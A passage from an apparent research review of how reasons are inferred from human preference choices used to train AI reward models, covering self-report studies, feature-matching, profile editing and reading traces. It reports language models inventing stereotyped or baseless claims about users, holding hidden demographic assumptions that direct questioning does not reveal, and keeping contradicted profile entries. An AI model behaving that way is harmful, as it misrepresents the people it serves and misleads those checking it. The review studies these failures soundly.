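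Since observers achieved a correlation of 0.63 from watching alone, a participant's report could agree fairly well with a fitted model even if she did not remember her reasons and inferred them from her choices. Her report would then not be independent evidence for the reasons inferred by the model, because both would be based on the same choices.

Accuracy also varied widely between people, from near perfect to worse than chance. Each person's correlation was calculated from only nine pairs of numbers, so some of this variation is noise. Differences in how people chose, how well the models fitted and how well participants understood the questions explained at most about a quarter of the variation. None of the personality or ability measures, including questionnaires about self-insight, reliably predicted who would be accurate. A company therefore can't identify the annotators who report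 their reasons most accurately by asking them how well they know themselves.

### Reports about judgments that change

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) raises the further problem that a person's way of choosing can change before anyone asks about it. Participants saw pairs of imaginary patients and chose which one should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, expected years of life gained and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions over about a week or two. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time.

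The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Depending on the pair, they departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 percent of the time. At the 20 percent rate, a person would answer the same pair differently on two occasions 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Answers were less stable when a pair involved harder trade-offs and when a person considered more features.

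At the end of the fifth session, participants scored how strongly each feature had influenced them, ranked the features and could describe their strategy in words. Keswani and colleagues compared these reports with each feature's importance in models fitted to each participant's choices. They measured importance with Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among the features according to each one's contribution.

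The scores from people with the steadiest answers differed most from the fitted importances, though one might expect these people to describe themselves best. They seemed to use only a few features while reporting that more had mattered. The difference between groups was only borderline significant for the scores (p = 0.05) and not significant for the rankings or written strategies.

The scoring scale may have contributed to the gap. It ran from −3 to 3, and the researchers converted the sizes of the scores into shares. Suppose a participant's choices depended 90 percent on life years gained and 10 percent on waiting time. Even if she scores life years 3 and waiting time 1, her reported shares are 75 and 25 percent. She can give life years a larger share only by scoring waiting time 0, which denies that it had any influence. Participants may also have sincerely regarded several features as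 reasons in a patient's favor, even though those features rarely changed their decisions.

A single report at the end also can't accurately describe every session if the weights people give to features change over time. Participants with steadier answers relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on, while some of the others changed how much weight they gave several features from session to session. For participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, the models' error rates on new choices were 5 to 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group, depending on the type of model.

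### Why the findings differ

Differences between the tasks explain much of the apparent conflict. In Morris and colleagues' studies, a table showed every attribute with a label, and the questions afterwards used the same labels. Participants never had to notice an attribute such as traffic or find a word for it. An annotator who compares two chatbot responses reads unlabeled text, so she has to identify what she is reacting to before she can report it.

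Reporting how much weight one usually gives a criterion is different from explaining a particular choice. Suppose an annotator says she chooses mainly by accuracy, and she did so in 80 of her 100 choices. In the other 20 pairs, the responses were equally accurate and she chose by length. Her general report is correct, but if she gives accuracy as her reason for one of those 20 choices, that explanation is false. She could also remember exactly which false claim made her reject one response without knowing how much she usually cares about accuracy.

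People may also need to be told in advance to pay attention to how they choose. Morris and colleagues told participants this at the start, but did not tell them they would be asked about it later. Nisbett and Wilson had written that their own studies did not show what people could report after such an instruction. Participants in the choice blindness experiments received no comparable instruction. No experiment has varied all three conditions separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

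Most annotators who write explanations work under conditions less favorable to accurate reports. They read free text, explain single choices and usually have no reason to monitor their own thinking. A company could get more accurate reports by telling annotators at the start to notice what sways them, and by asking after a batch of comparisons how much length, tone and accuracy had mattered. However, the instruction might change how they choose, and a fixed list of questions, like a fixed list of features, misses any reason that isn't on it.

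### When a report and a fitted weight disagree

When a reported weight differs from a fitted one, either could be wrong. Morris and colleagues found that only 40 percent of people chose by adding up weighted attributes, the method that earlier studies had assumed everyone used. Suppose a renter notices which home is bigger but not by how much. A model that assumes she responds to every extra square foot will describe her choices badly, and her accurate report may then look mistaken. Morris and colleagues' procedure identified the right shortcuts for more than 80 percent of simulated decision-makers, but it also assumes that attributes don't interact and that weights stay constant.

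Different measures of the same model can also disagree. Suppose a renter refuses any home beside a highway and otherwise picks the larger one. If one pair in twenty includes a home beside a highway, her refusal decides at most five of her 100 choices. The highway would have a low average importance across those choices but a large coefficient in a regression. She could truthfully report that nothing matters more to her than avoiding a highway, which would agree with the coefficient but not with the average importance.

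Weights fitted to annotators' comparisons are even weaker evidence of people's reasons than those in the home-rental studies. In those studies, the researchers controlled every attribute, so a fitted weight reflects how that attribute affected choices. Ordinary preference data lack that control. If an annotator writes that she rejected a response because it made a false claim, and a model attributes her choice to length, her account may well be more accurate.

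Stated reasons are therefore too unreliable to be the standard for checking inferred reasons, but they can be useful evidence if researchers know how reliable they are for a given task. A company could estimate this by having annotators compare responses in which length, citations and errors vary independently, asking how much each factor mattered to them, and checking their answers against their choices. It would have to repeat the test for each person, because Morris and colleagues did not establish whether someone who reports accurately once will do so again.

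## Checking inferred reasons against annotators' explanations

A method can infer reasons from the choices in Community Alignment without seeing the annotators' written explanations, so those explanations can serve as a separate check on the inferred reasons.

### Matching features to explanations

Movva and colleagues took 5,000 random pairs from the dataset. For each pair, they selected the four most active features from their sparse autoencoder, which are the properties on which the two responses differed most. They then used a language model to identify which of these features the annotator's explanation mentioned. The explanation mentioned at least one of the four in 60.4 percent of pairs.

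The 60.4 percent match rate needs a baseline, because explanations often mention common topics such as format or practicality, which a list of four features will sometimes include by chance. When the researchers used four random features that were inactive in the pair, 33.3 percent of explanations still matched. If chance matches are equally common for active features, about 41 percent of explanations match for reasons other than chance, since (60.4 − 33.3)/(100 − 33.3) = 0.41.

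Even 41 percent may overestimate how often the features capture the annotator's reason. Active features describe real differences between the responses, so an annotator who just describes the response she chose will tend to mention them, whatever her reason for choosing it. In Wu's experiment, the explanations of participants who praised a response they had rejected would often have matched too. A stricter baseline would use features that are active in the pair but don't help predict annotators' choices.

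The autoencoder doesn't use the annotators' choices, so a match shows only that the annotator mentioned a real difference between the responses. It doesn't show whether the regression gave that difference the right weight, or even the right sign. Movva and colleagues told the language model to ignore direction, so an annotator's comment that they "really liked the discussion of AI" would match the feature "does not discuss AI".

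The language model can overstate agreement by interpreting explanations too generously. One annotator loved "the idea of an alternative lifestyle in the bohemian quarter", and the model counted this as a match for recommending hidden, off-the-beaten-path options. She may have meant that, but people can also love bohemian neighborhoods that are full of tourists. The model was instructed to reject loose matches, and any generous interpretation should raise the baseline too. But it probably raises the main figure more, because active features are usually closer to the subject of the explanation, which leaves more room for interpretation. People could judge a sample of the same matches to show how large this effect is.

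Explanations that don't match the inferred reasons are also informative. One annotator liked a response for making clear that the design program Sketch was made for iOS. The response had actually said macOS, and the pair's strongest feature was an impersonal, analytical style. No general feature of style or topic could have captured her stated reason, because it concerned a specific fact.

### Letting people correct the inferences

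Matching leaves the annotator out of the comparison, since someone else decides whether her words fit the inferred reason. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz and colleagues show people the inferences and let them object. Their method first needs a vocabulary of possible reasons, which it builds in five steps:

1. The program draws pairs of options, such as two films, some similar and some very different.
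2. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option.
3. The model condenses these reasons into a short list of named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" or "action intensity", and describes the low and high end of each.
4. The model compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model turns its verdicts into scores.
5. A regression finds the direction in embedding space that best predicts the scores on each dimension.

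These steps use no human choices. They reduce a 4,096-number embedding to ten dimensions, so a person's choices need to determine only ten weights. The ten dimensions come from what the language model has learned about why people usually choose films or courses of action.

After each choice, the page showed three statements that the model would infer from it, for the dimensions on which the options differed most. Someone who picked the film with much more action might read that she loves action intensity. One group of participants could affirm or remove each statement. Another group could move each statement along a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

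Suppose the page makes a statement about action after four of a participant's choices, with strengths of 2, 2, −1 and −1. She affirms the first two. She removes the others because she picked those films for their humor, although they had less action. Each removed statement counts as zero, so her feedback value for action is (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1, where the unedited statements would have averaged 0.5. After rescaling these values, the program chooses the weights θ that minimize

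−Σ log P(her choice) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term penalizes a poor fit to her choices, the second penalizes large weights, and the third pulls the weights towards her feedback values θ̄. If μ is zero, her edits have no effect on the weights.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. The researchers repeatedly fitted the model to all but one of a person's choices and predicted the one left out. For participants who saw no statements, predictions were more accurate with the named dimensions than with ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films, or about one and a half more correct predictions per 20 choices.

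Random directions are an easy baseline to beat. On average, ten random directions out of 4,096 capture about 0.2 percent of the variation between options, while the named dimensions capture about 15 percent. Principal component analysis is a tougher baseline. The named dimensions predicted choices better than its directions on dilemmas but only about equally well on films. Since its directions have no names, the gain on films doesn't show that the names describe people's reasons.

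The other two groups show what the edits added. The table compares a model that used each person's edits with one that used the same named dimensions without the edits. Accuracy is in percentage points. For the profiles, participants used a six-point scale to compare the two models' summaries of their preferences. A positive number favors the model with edits.

| Type of edit | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Profile, dilemmas | Profile, films |
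|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Choose a level | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.64 | +1.37 |

The edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. The gap between the models with and without edits shrank as they saw more choices, as one would expect if edits supply information that the choices would eventually provide.

### When people endorse a profile that predicts no better

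Affirming and removing statements did not improve accuracy on films (the change of −0.7 is well within chance variation), but people clearly preferred the resulting profiles. People can therefore prefer a profile that predicts no more accurately, and this result has more than one possible interpretation.

People may have preferred a profile because it repeated what they had just told the program, in which case we would learn little about their choices from that preference. They may also like a profile because it is flattering or general enough to fit anyone. Nearly half of Ryan and colleagues' personas seemed to fit participants picked at random. Showing each person a profile built from someone else's edits would help measure how much of the preference comes from flattery or generality.

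The profile may also be right about reasons that seldom decide a choice. Someone may care a great deal about historical authenticity, but if few of her 20 pairs include a historical film, weighting it correctly hardly changes the predictions. Her endorsement of the profile would then be better evidence of her reasons than the accuracy figure. Conversely, the annotator who avoids bullet points without noticing would remove a statement about them even though it improved the predictions.

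Different model settings may also contribute. During the session, the program generated the profiles with fixed settings that gave people's edits a strong influence. The accuracy figures come from settings that the researchers tuned afterwards, usually giving the edits less influence. The table therefore doesn't give the accuracy of exactly the same models that produced the profiles people preferred. Participants also rated one prediction from each model for a new pair and favored the model with edits, including on films, but one prediction per model is a small test.

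The gains in accuracy also warrant some caution because participants read statements about themselves after every choice. Someone who has just affirmed that she prioritizes moral integrity may judge the next dilemma with integrity in mind. Her edits would then predict her later choices partly because they influenced them. Comparing two models on the same choices doesn't remove this effect.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also built 15 dimensions for chatbot responses, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, but did not test them with people. These dimensions capture only 6 percent of the variation between responses, less than half the share for films or dilemmas, so annotators would probably find more of their reasons missing from this list than from the other two.

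### Drawing out reasons in conversation

In a conversation, people can give reasons that no predefined list includes. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system in which a person comments on a few recordings of an AI agent's behavior, and a language model guesses which features she is using and suggests others she might have overlooked. She replies to both, can revise her comments, and then explains her view of a case the model is unsure about. Finally, a language model reads the whole conversation and predicts her judgments of new cases.

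In one study, 21 people judged whether a simulated agent that picked apples near other agents' orchards behaved respectfully. In another, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should harm when harm was unavoidable. The researchers compared the system with a version that collected comments on examples but didn't discuss them. In the apple study, accuracy was 68 percent with discussion and 59 percent without it. These figures average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful cases so that the more common label doesn't dominate. In the car study, accuracy was 65 percent with discussion and 53 percent without it, but with so few people the improvement could plausibly be from 4 to 27 points.

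Participants labelled the test cases after the conversation, so part of the improvement may come from people bringing their judgments into line with it. In interviews, several said the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant. A person who adopts a suggested criterion will apply it to the test cases, and the model's input includes the conversation in which it was suggested. This is not a problem if the aim is to learn what people think on reflection, which is what Blair and colleagues want. But an annotator's reasons after such a conversation may differ from the reasons behind choices she made a month earlier. To check those earlier reasons, researchers would have to test the model on judgments collected before the conversation.

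The conversations revealed differences that a shared rubric would hide. Participants used 12 features in total to judge respect, and only two of them used the same set. One participant looked only at whether the agent stayed in its own part of the orchard, while three others used seven features each. But being able to describe one's criteria doesn't guarantee good predictions. In the car study, small neural networks trained on 30 of a person's labels, without explanations, reached 79 percent. One participant in that study said they had decided several hard cases by "vibes", and in such cases there may be no further reason to find.

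### Justifications written during annotation

Asking annotators for a reason with each choice takes less effort than holding a conversation with them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released what they believed to be the first open general-purpose preference dataset with human-written justifications. Most tasks had three to five annotators, who each chose between two responses and explained why, typically in about 100 words.

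The researchers then trained language models to compare responses, using either the justifications or only the choices. On the original RewardBench test, the model trained on justifications scored 88.1 and the model trained on choices alone scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn why one response is better more effectively by itself than from people's explanations. The lower score doesn't show that the explanations were false, since learning to write 100 words of comparison is harder than learning to output one label, and the dataset had fewer than 7,000 tasks. Models have also improved greatly since 2024, so the result might be different today.

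These justifications are weak evidence about what annotators would have cared about without instructions, because the guidelines ranked following the prompt first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They also included a rule to prefer the shorter answer if everything else was equal.

Annotators' reasons are hard to count. Wang and colleagues searched for keywords such as "accurate" and "wrong" and found that 12.9 percent of justifications mentioned correctness. When a language model classified the same texts, the figure was 61.4 percent. For helpfulness, the keyword figure was 11.0 percent and the model's was 77.5 percent. Keyword searches miss paraphrases, while a model asked "does this discuss helpfulness?" may answer yes for almost any comparison of two answers. The two methods put the criteria in a similar order, but neither reliably measures how many annotators had a particular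 reason.

Annotators' explanations can also mislead by omission. Only 1.4 percent of the justifications mentioned agreement with the user's views or a match with the user's writing style. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. But earlier research on sycophancy found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of people's choices in another dataset. Annotators may be influenced by agreement without noticing it, or notice it and prefer not to write it down. In either case, their justifications would look the same as if agreement had no influence.

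### Each annotator's way of explaining

Researchers can check one person's justifications against one another. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets in which the same four annotators labelled pairs of sentences and explained every label. In one, the annotators decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers converted each label and explanation into an embedding, removed the part that came from the sentences, and trained a classifier to identify the annotator.

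The classifier was right 57.3 percent of the time when given a single explanation, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and 96.4 percent of the time when given the average of 50 explanations by the same person. People therefore have stable ways of explaining their judgments, but a single explanation is only weak evidence of them. For preference data, this suggests comparing an annotator's inferred reasons with her explanations both one at a time and many together.

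An annotator's explanations can be stable without reflecting stable reasons. One annotator wrote longer explanations than the others, and another used words such as "might" and "could" more often. Annotators could still be identified after the researchers removed the traces of such habits that a linear model could detect, so the explanations probably differed in more than surface style. Some annotators seemed to interpret the task in their own way, for example by treating anything the first sentence didn't state as undecided.

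Chen and colleagues also trained language models to imitate each annotator. In the last stage, they taught the model to prefer the annotator's own explanation to one by another annotator who had given the same label. With one of the models, the classifier's average confidence that the output came from the right annotator rose from 84.5 to 86.7 percent, while accuracy on the annotator's labels fell from 63.8 to 62.7 percent. The changes are small, but like the film profiles, they suggest that a model can get better at sounding like a person without getting better at predicting her decisions. A model-written explanation in an annotator's style is therefore no evidence that she had the reason it gives. The study covers at most eight annotators and includes no comparisons of chatbot responses.

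### What annotators read

All these checks rely on what people say, but reading behavior provides evidence that doesn't depend on their self-knowledge. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, with three people for each of 1,000 pairs. The page blurred all the text, and participants moved the mouse over words to reveal them. The program recorded which words each person uncovered and for how long.

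Participants reread part of the text in 54 percent of trials. They reread the response they eventually chose in 38.4 percent of trials and the rejected one in 25.4 percent. They also skipped words, mostly near the ends of responses, and skipped more in the rejected response (about 22 words on average) than in the chosen one (about 16). Some of these were short words that readers normally pass over, but skipping increased towards the end apparently because many participants had made up their minds partway through.

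This evidence can rule out some inferred reasons. Suppose an annotator's inferred reason for rejecting the long ibuprofen answer is its false claim that food removes the risk. If the claim is in the last bullet point and she never uncovered that bullet point, the claim can't have been her reason. An explanation she writes afterwards can be ruled out in the same way if it cites a passage she first read while writing it. Most methods compute features from the complete responses, so they can attribute annotators' choices to endings the annotators never read. Recomputing the features from only the words each person uncovered would remove this error.

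Reading a passage doesn't show that it counted for or against a response. One participant spent a long time on the odd remark that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon", and then chose the response that contained it. Rereading is also hard to interpret. Of the participants who reread anything, 74 percent returned last to the response they chose, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a final check. If so, much of the time people spend on the chosen response comes after the decision and can't have influenced it.

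The blurred page still shows how long a response is, so it can't rule out length as a reason. Some people in a pilot study complained that uncovering words slowed them down, so they may have skipped more than they would on an ordinary page. After each choice, participants also picked a reason from a short list, such as "more accurate" or "more concise". People who gave the same reason were only slightly more likely to agree on which response was better, and the link fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

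### A study that combines the checks

These methods have different weaknesses, so one study could use each to compensate for the others. The order of the steps matters, because asking people about their reasons can change how they choose.

1. Annotators compare 80 pairs of medical answers on a page that records what they read. They write a short explanation after 20 randomly selected pairs, with both responses in view and the option of writing that they don't know. A control group writes no explanations, to show whether the request changes people's choices.
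2. Researchers fit their method to 60 of each person's choices, without the explanations, and fix the inferred reasons before going further. They test the predictions on the other 20 choices.
3. They discard any inferred reason that depends on a passage the annotator never uncovered, and count how often this happens.
4. Human judges match each explanation to one of four candidates: the inferred reason, the same reason with its direction reversed, a reason inferred for someone else who chose the same response, and a real difference between the responses that has little weight in the annotator's model. The judges don't know which is which. Guessing would give 25 percent, with a standard error of about 2 points for 400 independent explanations.
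5. Only then do annotators see their inferred reasons, mixed with decoys, and affirm, remove or rewrite them.
6. They compare 20 new pairs, in some of which an editor has changed only the feature that the inferred reason names.

The researchers can then test each person's edits on the choices she made both before and after seeing the list. If the edits improve predictions of only the later choices, seeing the list probably changed how she chose. If they also improve predictions of the earlier choices, she knew something about her choices that the model had not captured. About 150 people in each group should be enough to detect a gain of 3 points, judging by the variation between people in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiment on dilemmas.

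Suppose the method returns "shorter" for the annotator who picked the 60-word ibuprofen answer, and this predicts 80 percent of her other choices. The reading record shows she uncovered the false claim about food in the long answer. She wrote that this answer "gets the part about food wrong", which a judge matched to accuracy. She later removed "shorter" from her list, and when an editor shortened the long answer but kept the false claim, she still rejected it. The researchers should then record the false claim as her reason for this choice, even though "shorter" still predicts her next one well.

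## Attributing reasons that people do not hold

Community Alignment's annotators strongly disfavor responses that emphasize environmental sustainability. At equal length, Movva and colleagues estimate a drop of 34 percentage points in predicted win rate, so such a response wins only about a third of its comparisons. They conclude that annotators probably rejected these responses because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompt. In one pair, a user wants stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommends renting or thrift shopping because it is eco-friendly. In another, a beginner asks for help building a website, and the rejected response recommends a host that uses renewable energy. The drop in win rate alone could lead someone to infer that the annotators don't care about the environment, but 75 percent of them identify as centrist or left-leaning.

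The annotators' politics are weak evidence for this conclusion. If the other quarter of annotators always rejected such responses and everyone else chose at random, the responses would win 37.5 percent of the time. The estimates for individual annotators are more informative. The average slope for sustainability is −0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so if the slopes follow a normal curve, about 90 percent of annotators disfavor it, which is too many to explain by the views of a quarter of annotators. One annotator praised a restaurant recommendation for its "locally sourced and sustainable" ingredients, which suggests that sustainability can count in a response's favor when it fits the question.

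Irrelevance is still an inferred reason, and it fits some examples better than others. One user asked what was driving the growth of remote work, and the rejected response mentioned lower emissions from commuting. Lower emissions are on topic, though an annotator might doubt that they are a main cause.

On LMArena, refusing a request lowers a response's predicted win rate by 31 points, the largest effect found. Where this feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found that one response correctly refused a toxic request while the other often supplied unsafe content. People who type such requests therefore tend to vote for the chatbot that complies. Their values remain unclear, because a voter may want the harmful content or may be testing the chatbot's safeguards, researching a crime novel or reacting to a preachy tone. The vote also doesn't show whether she would want the chatbot to give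 a stranger the same answer.

Avoiding sexual content lowers a response's win rate by 14 points, and this effect did not change when the researchers removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal. Dislike of refusals therefore can't explain all of these votes. Some voters apparently want the content itself, or dislike evasive answers even when they aren't outright refusals.

### From a good fit to a false attribution

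These cases suggest a general argument for concern:

1. A method returns one reason for a set of choices.
2. Other reasons fit those choices about as well.
3. The competing reasons predict different choices in new situations, or imply different things about the person.
4. Whoever uses the result takes it to be the person's own view.
5. So some people get credit for views they do not hold.

Most methods return a single answer, such as a vector, a persona or a list of principles. Some also report uncertainty, but usually about the size of a weight rather than about which of several explanations is true.

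Whether other reasons fit an annotator's choices equally well depends on the data. Pairs that differ in only one feature can rule out many explanations, but ordinary datasets contain few such pairs. Ruling out other reasons is hardest for individual annotators, who may have made only a handful of choices. Ryan and colleagues call this problem "preference attribution" and name it as a main challenge for their persona method.

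Some differences between competing reasons don't matter. A developer would do the same thing whether annotators preferred a response because it was "shorter" or because it "contains fewer words". The difference matters when annotators might have rejected environmental advice either because it was irrelevant or because they were hostile to environmental aims, since these reasons predict opposite choices when a user asks how to reduce the emissions from a trip.

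There is less direct evidence that users of these methods mistake the output for the annotators' own views. Some researchers describe extracted phrases as the preferences that produced the choices, while others warn against reading them that way. A study could test this directly by giving developers such output and asking what they conclude about the annotators.

If all its premises are true, the argument shows that a good fit to the choices does not protect against false attributions, though not how common they are. If two reasons fit equally well and a researcher has no other evidence, she will pick the wrong one about half the time. Background knowledge can improve those odds, as it did with the outfits.

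### Reading an average into a person

The simplest form of this error is applying a group's average to one of its members. The slopes for sustainability imply that about 10 percent of annotators favor it, so "dislikes sustainability" would be wrong even as a description of those annotators' choices. The corresponding figure for prose in place of lists was 18 percent.

Developers can easily attribute an average preference to an individual because the average may be all they have. A company that wants to personalize its chatbot for a user with five recorded choices will rely mostly on what other people chose. That is sensible for prediction, but if the company then records the prediction in a profile as the user's preference, it presents other people's choices as the user's own.

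### Reasons supplied by a language model

A language model can almost always produce a plausible reason for a choice. Ryan and colleagues describe the reasoning in the first step of their method as "purely speculation", because the model knows nothing about the user at that point. They then keep the explanations that best predict some of the user's other choices. With so few choices per user, useless explanations can easily pass this test by chance. If a program tries ten useless sets of explanations on four choices, and each set predicts each choice correctly half the time, there is a 48 percent chance that at least one set gets all four right.

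In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured how much language models invent about people. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users and asked for personalized content, such as a gift suggestion or a description of the user's apartment. A separate model judged 143,616 claims about the users. On average, 10.5 percent of a model's claims relied on stereotypes and 31.1 percent had no basis. The combined share ranged from 27 percent for gifts to 58 percent for apartments.

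A model practically has to invent details to describe an apartment it hasn't seen, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for explaining a choice. The study also included no pairwise comparisons. The rates depended heavily on the wording of the request. When Sun and colleagues asked the same models to list what they could infer and link each inference to evidence, the judge found errors in fewer than 5 percent.

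Stereotypes can also affect what a model infers about a user without appearing in its answers. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested three small open models on scripted conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the user's demographic group from the model's internal activity. With Gemma 2, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8 percent of conversations that mentioned stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4 percent of neutral ones. Even when users stated their gender, the probe for Llama 3.1 got it wrong up to 38.6 percent of the time if they discussed topics stereotypical of another gender.

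When asked directly about a user's demographics, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 percent of answers, so questioning a model would not have revealed the assumption. Such an assumption could also distort a model's explanation of someone's choices. Suppose a man asks about clothing design and picks the gentler of two replies because it names a cheaper fabric. A model that assumes he is a woman might attribute his choice to a preference for a gentle tone.

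Invented details can also depend on which model a researcher uses. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had models create personas from personality-test answers alone. Two Llama models produced mostly male personas, GPT-3.5 and a Claude 3.5 model tended to produce female ones, and GPT-4o made 29 percent of its personas non-binary. The test answers did not include gender, so these differences come more from the models than from the people who took the test.

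### Suggested reasons that people adopt

An attribution can also start out false and become true, or at least something the person sincerely endorses. The best evidence comes from experiments that gave people false feedback about their answers. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in two Swedish cities shortly before the 2010 election. Participants marked how they intended to vote and rated 12 statements that divided the left and right coalitions. For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly covered the answers with a sheet that favored the other side, then asked them to explain some of the altered answers.

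Participants corrected only 22 percent of the altered answers they had to explain, usually saying that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Ninety-two percent accepted a total score that contradicted their original position. When they marked their voting intention again, it had moved an average of 15.9 millimeters towards the false score on a 100-millimeter scale. Among 47 people whose answers the experimenters did not alter, the shift was 1.7 millimeters. One participant in ten switched from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other.

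Such changes remained about a week later in *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, and were largest among people who had been free to make up justifications. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) also found the effect outside politics. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, false feedback about which face people had chosen affected their second choice and raised their later ratings of the face they had originally rejected.

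These experiments falsified people's answers, not their reasons, so they are indirect evidence of what happens when a program shows an annotator a false reason. Still, the participants gave reasons for positions they had not taken and then moved towards those positions. An annotator who reads that she values brevity might likewise start to look for it. She would then recognize the reason as her own and choose accordingly, so the attribution would pass two of the usual tests even though it was false when the program made it.

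People also readily accept a machine's version of their views. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers composed a paragraph stating an opinion and then edited an AI version of it. They preferred the AI version in 63 percent of 4,503 cases. In about half of those, or a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words did. The AI version may have expressed some people's views better, and others may have adopted a slightly different view because it was well put.

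### Does it matter if the predictions are right?

A developer might object that only prediction matters, and choices do predict well. Ellis and Huang (2026) found in *Should I State or Should I Show?* that as few as two of a person's choices were as useful for prediction as a prompt in which the person described their preferences. Developers can also make some decisions without knowing voters' reasons, such as not letting a chatbot learn from votes for unsafe content. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 LMArena pairs in which voters had favored unsafe content over a refusal. Training on the edited data raised a reward model's score on a safety test from 8.9 percent to 46.2 percent; guessing would score 25 percent.

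This objection holds as long as new cases resemble the old ones and nobody treats the prediction as a description of the person. A model that penalizes sustainability may be accurate on questions about outfits but fail on questions about recycling.

Predictions can also become more accurate without containing any information about people. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people one box with a guaranteed dollar and a second that might hold three dollars. People could take both boxes or only the second. They were told that the second box held money only if an AI had predicted they would take it alone. In one experiment, 41 percent gave up the guaranteed dollar, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel determined whether the second box held money. In another, 201 people played five rounds against a program that always made the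 same prediction about them, and its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent.

The gain came from the group that the program always predicted would take both boxes. Taking both also paid more, so these people may have learned to do it from their winnings. Either way, anyone who judged the program by its accuracy would have wrongly concluded that it had learned something about them.

### Can people correct the errors?

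People can correct some errors if they see them. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, had 20 employees rate their own communication style, then showed them their ratings side by side with ones that a language model had inferred from their workplace messages, along with the evidence. In 215 of the 411 recorded reviews, the participant took a clear position on a disagreement with the model. They rejected the model's rating in 142 of these, compromised in 42 and adopted it in 31.

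These people resisted far more often than the Swedish voters, probably because they could see their own ratings next to the model's, while the voters saw only the false record. Asking people for their own account before showing them an inferred one should therefore make correction more effective. Not every change of mind was a mistake, since some participants revised their ratings after the messages reminded them of things they had done.

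But people can correct a profile reliably only if they know their own reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people named urgency as their main reason for wanting help with a message, but urgency did not predict when they wanted help. A user who added "urgency" to her profile would have made it worse at predicting her choices. People may also endorse profiles that do not improve predictions. And most annotators never see what a method has inferred about them, so they cannot object.

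### What if there is no settled reason?

Annotators may often have no settled reason for a method to infer. Wu argues that people construct preferences while answering, influenced by the wording and the display. *How false feedback influences decision-makers' risk preferences* (2022) found that false feedback about people's earlier decisions changed how much risk they took, and similarly concluded that preferences are constructed "on the fly".

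A profile that lists "values brevity" attributes a lasting concern to the annotator, and is wrong if she had no such concern. She may still have acted on a reason she constructed on the spot. If she chose the shorter answer in one comparison because she thought a worried patient would finish it, it would be accurate to report that reason, but not to say that she always puts brevity first.

Some views are harder to change. About half of the Swedish participants whom the false score did not influence cited their ideological identity or past votes as a reason to ignore it. Some people evidently have settled commitments on some questions, and a method can describe those commitments incorrectly.

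### The harm done

A reward model can generalize badly if it learns a reason that annotators do not hold. HH-RLHF annotators disfavor responses that express uncertainty or deflect, by 14 points. They may only want an answer when a good one is available. Movva and colleagues warn that a model could instead learn to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether, which would make a chatbot overconfident on questions where it should be unsure.

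Misrepresentation harms people even if no model learns from it. A company could cite its annotators' choices as evidence that the public doesn't want to hear about the environment, and the annotators would have no way to reply. Errors about individuals can also persist. Sun and colleagues simulated eight rounds of conversation with two fictional users and had each model keep a profile. GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" for one user and kept it after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. No model removed an inference in response to a contradiction. But the instructions told the models to retain earlier entries, so this small test probably exaggerates the problem.

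The inferred reason may also concern something sensitive, such as religion or politics. In Community Alignment, the effect of sustainability varies significantly with annotators' politics, so a developer might try to infer an annotator's politics from her choices. Such an inference can be very weak even when the difference between groups is well established. Suppose 15 percent of left-leaning annotators and 5 percent of right-leaning ones favor sustainability, and the two groups are equally large. Learning that an annotator does not favor it raises the probability that she leans right from 50 percent to only 53. If the inference is correct, it exposes a view that she may have chosen not to disclose.

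### Safeguards

The most informative safeguard is to test explanations on pairs for which they predict different preferences. Each column below covers the case where one explanation accounts for an annotator's rejection of the sustainability responses.

| New pair | She wants the question answered | She dislikes lectures | She opposes environmental aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a question about cutting a trip's emissions: relevant tips or general travel advice, neither preachy | Relevant tips | Either | General advice |
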